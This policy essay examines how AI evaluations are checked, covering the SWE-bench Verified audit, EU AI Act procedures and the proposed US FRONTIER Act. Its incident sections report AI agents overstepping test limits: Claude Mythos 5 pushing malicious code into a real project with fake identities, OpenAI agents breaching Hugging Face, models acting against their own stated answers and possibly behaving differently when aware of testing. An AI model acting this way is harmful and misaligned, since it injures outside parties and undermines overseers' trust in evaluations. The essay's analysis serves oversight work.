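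Publication terms are a more visible limit. METR's confidentiality agreement let Anthropic inspect the 2025 review before publication. Anthropic changed nothing, and METR considered the arrangement reasonable because of an informal understanding that the inspection was meant to protect secrets, not to approve conclusions. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which the participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, although METR warns that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

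Access has improved in some recent cases. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR reports that they found several new weaknesses. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR after four incidents in which Claude models reached the real internet during security tests that should have been sealed off. The agreement, which initially runs for eight weeks, gives METR the transcripts and lets it talk to employees who are free to share confidential information. These terms are better for live questioning than those METR had in 2025, when it depended largely on volunteers, but they still require Anthropic's consent, which a regulator's examiner should not have to rely on.

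### SWE-bench Verified: tests that failed correct answers

For about 18 months, AI developers reported their models' scores on SWE-bench Verified as evidence of how well the models could do real software work. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a bug that programmers had already fixed in an open-source project. The model gets a description of the bug and the unfixed code, and writes a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see.

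In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop using these scores. OpenAI had created the Verified set in 2024 by having software engineers remove bad tasks from an older collection, with three experts reviewing each task. It was therefore only partly an outsider, but its audit also undermined scores that its competitors had published.

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the auditors examined the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The task counts below are calculated from the percentages OpenAI published.

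| What the engineers found | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that demand one particular way of writing the fix | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests that check for features the description never mentions | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious fault | 56 | 40.6% |

One task's tests, for example, required a function to have a specific name that the task description didn't give, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it chose a different name.

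The engineers found serious faults in 82 tasks, or 59.4% of those they audited. That share doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI had picked the tasks that were hardest for its model for the audit. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16.4% of the 500 were faulty. A model that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so models seemed close to the limit of what the test could measure.

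Part of the models' success was weak evidence of skill, because the tasks and their solutions are public and had ended up in the training data, a problem known as contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, enough to add about six percentage points to a score. One task's hidden tests required a setting that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

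To see how extensive this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns with each model and could adapt its questions to the previous answers. For at least some tasks, all three models reproduced the original programmers' fix or exact details of the task description. In the strongest cases, OpenAI also had another model check that GPT-5 had not given away too much of the answer.

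This was a kind of live examination in which AI models both asked and answered the questions. It worked because OpenAI had the original fix and could compare each answer with it. The answers were evidence of what the models had memorised, so nobody had to trust the models' assessments of themselves. There is no equivalent reference for checking a grader's explanation of its own marks.

OpenAI doesn't mention interviewing the engineers who approved the tasks in 2024. Such interviews would probably have achieved little, because the engineers had looked at each task carefully and presumably believed it was sound. The faults became clear when other engineers went through the tasks that a strong model kept failing. However, a regulator who read a developer's score could usefully have asked whether anyone had manually reviewed the attempts marked as failures.

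A regulator would have wanted the answer, because tests that reject correct work make a model look less capable than it is, while memorised answers make it look more capable. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. OpenAI now recommends another test, SWE-bench Pro. It found some contamination in that test too, but less.

### The UK test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real project

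In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm.

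UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later, covers 122 runs across seven models. In ten of them, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI acknowledged that it had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the companies' safety filters, and that nobody was monitoring the runs live. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by permitted means. AISI didn't think this fully explained the behaviour, because in other runs the agent had the right instructions and still went outside the limits.

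In a brief first public response, Anthropic told Axios that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). This response emphasised the test, whereas AISI had put at least as much emphasis on the model. Each organisation had an interest in its own emphasis, since AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model.

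By October the two accounts had moved closer together. Both organisations published longer investigations on 23 October. A few researchers on each side had complete transcripts, and a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agrees with AISI that Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in nine of 43 runs, and calls the conduct severely dishonest. This agreement supports the basic facts, but it is weaker evidence for their interpretation because the teams had shared and discussed their findings before publishing.

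The main question left from August was whether Mythos 5 acted on the assumption that the maintainer was part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. On long tasks, an agent works from a running summary of what it has done. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious code went in and added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person. They then either let the model continue in a sealed simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

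After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 gave the right answer when asked and then did the opposite. Six of the seven models the researchers compared frequently did the same, but the result depended on the wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models. An examiner who relied on a model's answers could therefore be wrong about what it would do, and could get a different impression by rephrasing the question.

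According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two teams disagree over whether the newer Claude models attacked less because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that awareness explains part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5. If they are right, the model's good behaviour in tests is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

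An examiner with the transcripts would have useful questions for both teams. The examiner could first ask AISI's staff which of the nine runs had the faulty prompt and how it got past whoever checked it. The records should answer the first question, but probably only the people involved can answer the second. AISI also concedes that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Someone at AISI knows when staff last discussed the subject and whether anyone objected, so the examiner could ask about that too.

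Two choices in the later analysis also deserve questions. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often, yet they kept Opus 5.5, whose results they partly attribute to its awareness of being tested. The two models may differ in the kind or degree of their awareness, but an examiner should ask what the exclusion rule was and when they adopted it. They also listed 15 bad arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated, and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. If they wrote the list after reading Mythos 5's answers, it would naturally fit that model best.

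Anthropic's staff could answer questions that AISI can't. Järviniemi and colleagues wonder whether the company's safety training works less well on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions, and note that finding out would take detailed information about the training. Anthropic's staff could also say whether anyone there saw similar behaviour in internal tests before July, and what evidence the company has that training improved the newer models, apart from tests that those models may have recognised. Both teams could say whether either changed a conclusion after their discussions.

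An appointed examiner may still be needed even though AISI and Anthropic have partly opposed interests, which is rare in AI evaluation. AISI depends on developers for access to unreleased configurations of their models, and Anthropic has little to gain from embarrassing a government tester. They have reason to correct each other's factual errors, but less reason to challenge each other in public. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts for an independent review, which could provide some of that challenge.

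According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access and introduced live monitoring, and had resumed most of its testing by the start of October. The alert and AISI's own review led to these changes without a hearing.

### Evaluators before the US Senate

On 30 September 2026 two evaluators testified before the US Senate: Chris Painter, METR's president, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research. Of the four episodes, this one looks most like a live examination, since named people answered questions in public, but the hearing did not test a particular evaluation report.

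Painter's written testimony covered an incident in which OpenAI's models, acting on their own during safety testing, breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also covered patterns in the risks from AI agents across the industry and ways to anticipate them. These subjects suit a legislature, which has to decide whether a law is needed and what it should require. An examiner would have the much narrower task of questioning OpenAI's account of the breach, and would want to know how the test system was connected to the internet, what the first warning was and who saw it.

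Painter and Hobbhahn were the wrong witnesses for those questions. Neither works for OpenAI, so, like the substitute analysts in *Bullcoming* and *Smith*, they would largely have had to rely on other people's accounts of the test's details. They were well placed to compare companies and recommend policy. Hobbhahn, for example, has argued on social media that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a badly behaved model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. A senator can usefully ask him what the law should do about this, though test logs would not settle that question.

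A Senate hearing is also poorly suited to finding errors. Senators usually question witnesses for about five minutes each, and the next senator may change the subject just as an answer becomes worth pursuing. Many senators have little technical training, and some will want to make a point of their own.

The day before the hearing, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, published *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), which urges the government to evaluate systemic failures with a view to meaningful regulation. That is sensible advice for Congress, which, unlike the examiner of a single report, can look across organisations. In the Hugging Face breach, the UK incident and Anthropic's four incidents, a model being tested acted against real systems outside the test, so a rule that covered only public releases would miss all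 of them.

But a systemic investigation needs reliable facts about each case. Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, and their staff can interview engineers privately before a public hearing. If committees subpoenaed the logs first, senators could compare the testimony with them. Otherwise the hearing may produce a good discussion of AI risk without testing the companies' accounts of what happened.

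### What companies do with outside findings

Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to measure how often developers ignore the faults that third-party evaluators find in their AI systems. Harvard's Belfer Center published the study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in November 2026. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them.

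The researchers classified a minority of those findings, 211, as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a public response in which the company described a specific and proportionate remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the finding. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no such response.

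The true rate of inaction on serious findings is likely to be lower than 86%, though nobody outside the companies can tell how much lower. A company may fix a problem quietly because announcing the fix would draw attention to the weakness or invite a lawsuit, and it may fix a problem it already knew about without crediting anyone. The definition also leaves out some real effects of outside criticism. When Anthropic corrected its report after METR's question about training, the correction changed what readers could believe about the model but didn't change the model, so it would probably not count.

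If a company fixed the fault, the regulator should be able to learn when and how, and whether anyone tested the fix. The researchers found that governments had done little in response to the 211 adverse findings. They could document some use in policy for 40 of them, and only one case involved binding action. After comparing AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, they recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

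A live examination would help with only part of this. An examiner could ask a developer what it did about each adverse finding and get an answer on the record, which would at least show which problems it had fixed quietly and which it had neglected. In many cases, a law requiring a written reply by a fixed date would produce the same information more cheaply. The examiner would be more useful when the reply is vague, or when the developer says it fixed the problem and the evaluator who found it disagrees.

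## The EU AI Act: written observations and no oral hearing

Outside evaluators can't make a developer respond to their findings, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can. It acts through its AI Office, and the AI Act calls the developer of a model its "provider". The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out its powers over general-purpose models in four articles:

- Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
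- Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model when that information is insufficient, or to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.
- Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under *Article 101*, it can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

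A 3% fine would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The Commission can fine developers for negligence as well as intent, including for an incomplete answer to a request. If it asked for every run behind the hypothetical report of 300 failed attacks, and the developer carelessly left out the 20 discarded runs, the Commission could fine the developer even though nobody meant to hide them. California's law, by contrast, excuses false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

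### From the request for access to the reply

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to a copy of the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk (*Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026).

To get access to a model, the Commission adopts a decision specifying what it wants and by when. It can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers that host the model, and the ability to change the system's state during a test. It can also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. This is much more than outside evaluators usually get. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) supports this depth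 of access and cites METR's warning that its early tests of OpenAI's o3 were "not robust to sandbagging by the model".

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Uuk defends this power by arguing that a provider who could watch the tests might adapt the model to them. The trade association CCIA Europe (2026) objected that logs are essential for security, and that the Act itself requires providers to protect their models from attack. The final text allows the Commission to have logging turned off only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. When logging is off, the evaluators may hold the only raw record of the test.

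The Commission normally chooses its experts through an open call, from which it can build a standing list. It can also appoint members of the Act's scientific panel directly. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Before appointing an expert, the Commission considers their ties to AI companies, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months, and the expert must declare their interests. Uuk had pointed out that the draft required no such declaration. CCIA Europe had complained that providers could not object to an expert. Providers can now submit written observations, but an observation can end an appointment only if it proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria.

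If the Commission is considering a fine, it opens proceedings and later sends the provider its preliminary findings, which state in writing what it thinks the provider did wrong. Before opening proceedings, it can order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement. CCIA Europe argued that the Act gives the Commission no such power over models, and a court may have to settle that question. Uuk supported the power but called it arbitrary that the Commission can use it only before proceedings open. This limit matters less than it seems to, because the Commission can still ask for a restriction or recall under Article 93.

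The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. Under Regulation 2026/1755, the provider itself then gets the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. A limited number of named lawyers, economists and technical experts who aren't the provider's employees may see the unredacted file under terms that the Commission sets, but they can't tell the provider what the redacted parts contain.

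This protects other companies' secrets, but the engineers who know the model best can't inspect everything said about it. In exceptional cases, the Commission can also withhold a document even from the outside team, and neither the team nor the provider can see internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. The regulation does not specify whether an expert's raw test logs count as internal documents. If the findings mention the logs, the provider should get at least a redacted copy.

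The provider then replies in writing. The Commission must allow at least 21 days, may extend the deadline on a reasoned request, and can ignore anything that arrives late. The reply can't exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, about the length of a short book. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they only supply evidence and are proportionate in number and length. The draft had set a minimum of 14 days. CCIA Europe asked for four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases, along with a way to waive the page limit. The final version added a week to the minimum but didn't include a waiver.

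The regulation provides no oral hearing, and no stage at which the provider can question the Commission's experts.

### A right that belongs to the provider

Under Article 101 the Commission must give the provider "an opportunity to be heard" before fining it. This right protects the company from an unjust penalty but doesn't let anyone challenge the company's evidence on the public's behalf.

Suppose one of the Commission's experts repeats the attack on the simulated industrial network and reports six successes in 300 attempts. The developer suspects that the expert's prompt revealed a password. The developer can say so in its reply, and its outside technical expert can look for the password in the transcripts if they are in the file. But the Commission's expert does not have to answer, and the Commission decides who is right. If the Commission imposes a fine, the developer can challenge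 it before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

If the expert instead reports no successes, there will probably be no preliminary findings and no reply. An expert who didn't try hard enough would get the same result, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to check whether that happened. The regulation therefore tests alarming results better than reassuring ones, although a mistaken reassurance may do the public more harm than a false alarm.

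Outsiders have a small role. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider, and if the complaint leads to a case, the Commission must let the company comment before closing it. Uuk wanted the Commission to let independent researchers and civil society groups submit evidence during proceedings and to publish summaries of its evaluations, but the final regulation requires neither.

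### Can the Commission question the people who ran the tests?

The Commission can ask the provider detailed written questions, including who discarded a run and why, but it can't choose who answers. Under Article 91, the provider's legal representatives or lawyers supply the information, and the provider remains responsible for errors.

Before requesting information or access, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Article 92 mentions the developer's internal testing as a subject for it, so the dialogue seems the natural place to question evaluators. However, the dialogue is with the company, and the Act doesn't require any particular employee to attend or anyone to keep a transcript. The penalty for misleading information is tied to requests under Article 91, so it is uncertain whether it covers a misleading remark in a dialogue. A cautious official would therefore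 follow up every important oral answer with a written request.

The AI Office already holds informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. The European Commission calls them its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases in which they are not enough. Engineers may well attend these live discussions, and an official who knows the subject can ask follow-up questions. But the dialogues depend on cooperation, and the company decides whom to send. The power to demand employee-level access doesn't let officials question particular employees, because it covers the employees' tools and not the employees themselves.

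The Act does include a power to question staff, but it covers AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots that are built on models. Under *Article 75a*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, AI Office officials who inspect the premises of certain providers can ask staff for oral explanations and record the answers. Regulation 2026/1744 added this power this year, for reasons given in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The power applies to systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and to systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

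An official inspecting a chatbot might be able to ask an engineer how the company tested the underlying model. But the question must relate to the subject of the inspection, and the premises must be in the EU, while many of the people who test the leading models work in California or London. Using this power to question staff about a model evaluation would be legally untested. The Commission would have a clearer legal basis if legislators extended the power to models.

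People who work with a provider can also contact the AI Office through its confidential whistleblower tool, but this requires them to know that something is wrong and to decide to report it.

### The oral hearing in competition cases

The Commission gives companies more chances to speak in competition cases, where it also investigates, accuses and decides. A company that receives the Commission's objections can request an oral hearing in its written reply. A hearing officer independent of the investigating team conducts the hearing in private and has it recorded. The officer may let the company, complainants, the Commission's staff and national authorities ask questions. Nobody testifies under oath, and a company has no general right to cross-examine the people whose statements the Commission relies on.

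| | AI models | Competition cases |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions to the company | Yes | Yes |
| Oral questions to staff during an inspection | No express power | Yes |
| Interviews with people who agree to one | No express power | Yes |
| Minimum time to answer the Commission's case | 21 days | Normally four weeks |
| Oral hearing | None | If the company asks for one |

Evidence on the value of these hearings comes mostly from individual cases. In 2004 the Commission objected to a merger of the music businesses of Sony and Bertelsmann, held a hearing in June, and approved the merger in July. The hearing may have changed the Commission's mind, although the companies had also replied in writing. It is less clear that the change was right. An EU court annulled the approval in 2006 as poorly reasoned, and a higher court overturned that judgment in 2008.

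A case against Google suggests that hearings can matter for technical evidence. In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over its Android phone software. Part of the case relied on an economic analysis of whether an equally efficient rival could have competed with Google's payments to phone makers and network operators. Google asked for a hearing on the analysis, and the Commission refused. In 2022 the EU's General Court held that the refusal had infringed Google's rights of defence. It also found errors in the analysis. The court upheld most of the decision but reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. It found the errors after years of litigation, and nobody can say whether a hearing would have exposed them sooner.

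Lawyers have long complained that the commissioners who vote on the decision don't attend the hearing. A recording and the hearing officer's report are poor substitutes for watching someone struggle to answer a question. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by having the officials who will write the decision ask the questions.

### The case for writing, and what it misses

The Commission justifies the written procedure as efficient. The regulation's preamble presents short written observations as a way to keep proceedings quick while respecting the right to be heard. This argument deserves weight because the AI Office is small. Christoph describes its unit for the riskiest models as thinly staffed and cites a recommendation that it grow to at least 160 people by 2030. If a hearing took up five officials for three weeks, the office would complete fewer evaluations.

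Written observations also suit confidential and technical material better than a hearing does. A spoken answer about how a model defeated a security system could reveal the method to everyone in the room, whereas the Commission can redact a document line by line. A dispute about a margin of error is also easier to settle when the calculations are set out in a spreadsheet than when someone describes them aloud.

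These arguments are persuasive when a company is defending itself against a fine, and companies seem fairly content with them. In its response, CCIA Europe asked for more time, more pages and tighter secrecy, but not for an oral hearing. Its members may have realised that a hearing would also let officials question their staff.

The arguments for relying only on written observations are weaker when the Commission needs to know what happened during a test, because a single answer agreed within the company may hide a misunderstanding between the people who ran the test. A closed two-hour session with three engineers on one disputed point could still protect secrets and be efficient.

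### Requests sent between August and December 2026

The only reported uses of the Commission's new powers so far are written requests. Mätzler dates the first to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the news site Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* does not name the recipients.

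Asked in September about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by their AI agents, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The AI Office sent them because it thought the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

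In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The same newsletter describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check providers' evaluation results, because the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves.

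*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month. A company can report in writing how many incidents it had. But to learn whether an engineer noticed an early warning and what a manager did about it, the Commission will depend on records, a whistleblower, or the company's willingness to let that engineer talk.

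## The FRONTIER Act: a 30-day hearing on an emergency order

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the US Congress, would give AI developers the hearing that the EU's procedure lacks. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend an AI model in an emergency, and the developer could contest the order at a hearing within weeks. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan.

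The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. Its sponsors drew it from a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

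### How evidence would reach the Commerce Secretary

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. These are developers with revenue above $5 billion that spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safety practices are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the act, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

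The IVO could demand unredacted records and access to systems and to the developer's staff. The access to staff is an advance, because the European Commission has no express power to question the people who test a model. But the bill doesn't require the IVO to record its interviews or assign anyone to look for faults in the answers.

If the IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and that the developer's safeguards are inadequate, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", with no minimum probability, and does not specify what a referral must contain. When an IVO withdraws an earlier finding that a model was acceptable, it has seven days to submit a detailed report on its reasons. The Secretary could therefore receive the referral four days before the report.

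The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, but does not have to. The Secretary can also act without a referral, and against smaller developers that have no IVO. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would oversee the IVOs, but can ignore the advice.

### The timetable, day by day

The first order is provisional and requires only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The order takes effect when it is served (day 0 below). The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of receiving the request.

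A provisional order lapses on day 45, or seven days after the decision if that is sooner. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The table applies these rules to three invented cases.

| | Both sides take the full time | Both sides move quickly | Developer doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a hearing | Day 10 | Day 2 | None |
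| Secretary's decision | Day 40 | Day 16 | None |
| Provisional order lapses | Day 45 | Day 23 | Day 45 |
| Earliest final order | Day 40 | Day 16 | Day 11 |
| That final order lapses | Day 130 | Day 106 | Day 101 |

In the first case the Secretary has only five days to turn the hearing's results into a written finding. A Secretary who misses that deadline can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. A developer can tighten the schedule by applying on day 1, which forces a decision by day 31 and makes the provisional order lapse by day 38, but its lawyers would then have less time to prepare.

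A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but must make a new finding for each renewal. The right to a hearing covers only the provisional order, so a model could stay suspended for a year with only one hearing, held in the first six weeks. The developer could ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary would have to answer in writing within 14 days but would not have to hold a hearing.

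No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except in a constitutional challenge to the law itself. The Secretary could therefore stop a model for up to 45 days on poor evidence, then let the provisional order lapse without a judge ever examining that evidence. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Courts applying that standard normally work from the agency's record and do not hear new witnesses, so the hearing may be the only chance to question witnesses.

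### What happens at the hearing

The bill covers the hearing in two short paragraphs. The Secretary may appoint a hearing officer, must give the developer all the information the Secretary relied on, and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

The bill doesn't define that phrase. Federal contracting rules use it for suspending a company from government work, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. On that reading, the Secretary would not have to show that the danger was more likely than not. A low standard is defensible for a 45-day order meant to prevent mass deaths, but harder to defend if the developer gets no other hearing before 90-day orders that the Secretary can keep renewing.

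The bill also does not mention witnesses or give the developer a right to question the IVO's evaluators. It provides for a hearing but does not use the words "on the record", so the Administrative Procedure Act's provision for cross-examination probably would not apply. A hearing officer could still choose to call the evaluators, and the Under Secretary might be able to make their attendance a condition of an IVO's licence. But a department official who had only read the IVO's report could also present it, much as Greggory Longoni presented Elizabeth Rast's notes in *Smith v. Arizona*. The IVO may also have subcontracted part of the testing, so even the partner who signed the report may know little about how the tests went.

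Suppose an IVO tests a model on the simulated network attack using 12 set-ups, each with its own tools and prompts, and runs each set-up 25 times. The model succeeds three times (12%) with the best set-up and six times in 275 runs with the other 11. The referral states that the model "succeeded in 12% of attempts with the strongest set-up", and the Secretary suspends the model.

The developer would ask how many set-ups the IVO had tried. If all 12 had the same true success rate of 3%, at least one of them would reach three successes out of 25 about 37% of the time by luck. The IVO could reasonably answer that a real attacker would also try several set-ups and keep the best. Both points are fair, and running the best set-up again, perhaps 300 times, would settle the matter. The developer would also ask whether the IVO tested the version that customers use, with its safeguards on, and whether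 anyone on the testing team had disagreed with the referral.

The Secretary's lawyers would want to ask the developer's engineers whether they had seen the same attack succeed in their own tests and, if so, whom they told. They would also want to ask whether anyone has tested the safeguard that supposedly blocks the attack, and how many customers have access without it. But the bill gives the Secretary no power to summon these engineers to the hearing. The developer would have a strong incentive to send someone, since it wants the order lifted, but it could choose whom to send.

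The disclosure rule also has a gap. The developer is entitled to what the Secretary relied on, but if the Secretary read only the referral, the disclosed material might not include the results from the other 11 set-ups. The Under Secretary can demand the IVO's supporting materials, but the bill doesn't require the department to do so before a hearing, or to hand over evidence it had but discounted. The FDA's rules for formal hearings are better on this point because they also cover unfavourable documents.

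The developer may also have to respond before the department's case is complete. If the Secretary has published methods for judging this kind of risk, the department must apply them in a technical assessment before making the finding that supports a final order, but it doesn't need the assessment for a provisional order. The hearing could therefore end before the most important technical document exists, which is the same problem critics see in the NRC's new early hearings. If the Secretary has published no methods, the department doesn't have to prepare an assessment at all.

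### No hearing for a report that finds a model safe

Suppose the IVO had tried only the 11 weaker set-ups and reported that the developer's safeguards were adequate. There would be no order, and so no hearing. The report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer, and the developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

Hearings on orders alone would miss dangerous models that were reported as safe. Suppose IVOs report on 100 models, five of which are dangerous. They catch three of the five, miss two, and raise false alarms about two of the 95 safe models. If the Secretary acts on all five alarms, hearings could correct both false alarms. The reports on the two missed models would be among the 95 reassuring ones, which nobody has to defend.

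The bill has other checks on those reports, the most useful of which is the Under Secretary's power to order another assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" the findings. The IVO must report again within six months, and must issue a correction within seven days if it decides an earlier finding no longer holds. The department must revoke the IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. These checks are worth having, but the Under Secretary does not have to order repeat assessments, and the IVO would mostly be reviewing its own work. The bill doesn't require a repeat assessment to come from a different IVO or to use stronger set-ups.

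A hearing for developers is justified because an emergency order can stop a product that many people depend on, and violating it can cost $10 million a day, with prison for wilful offenders. The public has no comparable claim under *Mathews v. Eldridge* when the department accepts a favourable report, and the people a dangerous model might hurt don't yet know who they are.

But one-sided questioning may also affect what IVOs report. An evaluator can expect the developer's lawyers to go through its work line by line only if it raises an alarm. The 72-hour deadline for referring a danger starts only when the IVO "determines" that the danger exists, so a nervous IVO could put off that determination while it runs more tests.

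The bill's protection from lawsuits makes this worse. IVOs are immune from claims over harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The immunity covers an IVO that carelessly called a model safe, but it doesn't appear to cover one whose false alarm lost a developer money, since no catastrophe happened.

The developer also chooses its IVO. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, expects competition to reward excellence, because no developer wants an IVO with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. Competition probably does reward competence, but a thorough IVO may well be slower than a lax one, and on King's argument, a developer has no reason to prefer it. The threat of losing a licence encourages thoroughness, but how strongly will depend on how often the department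 checks.

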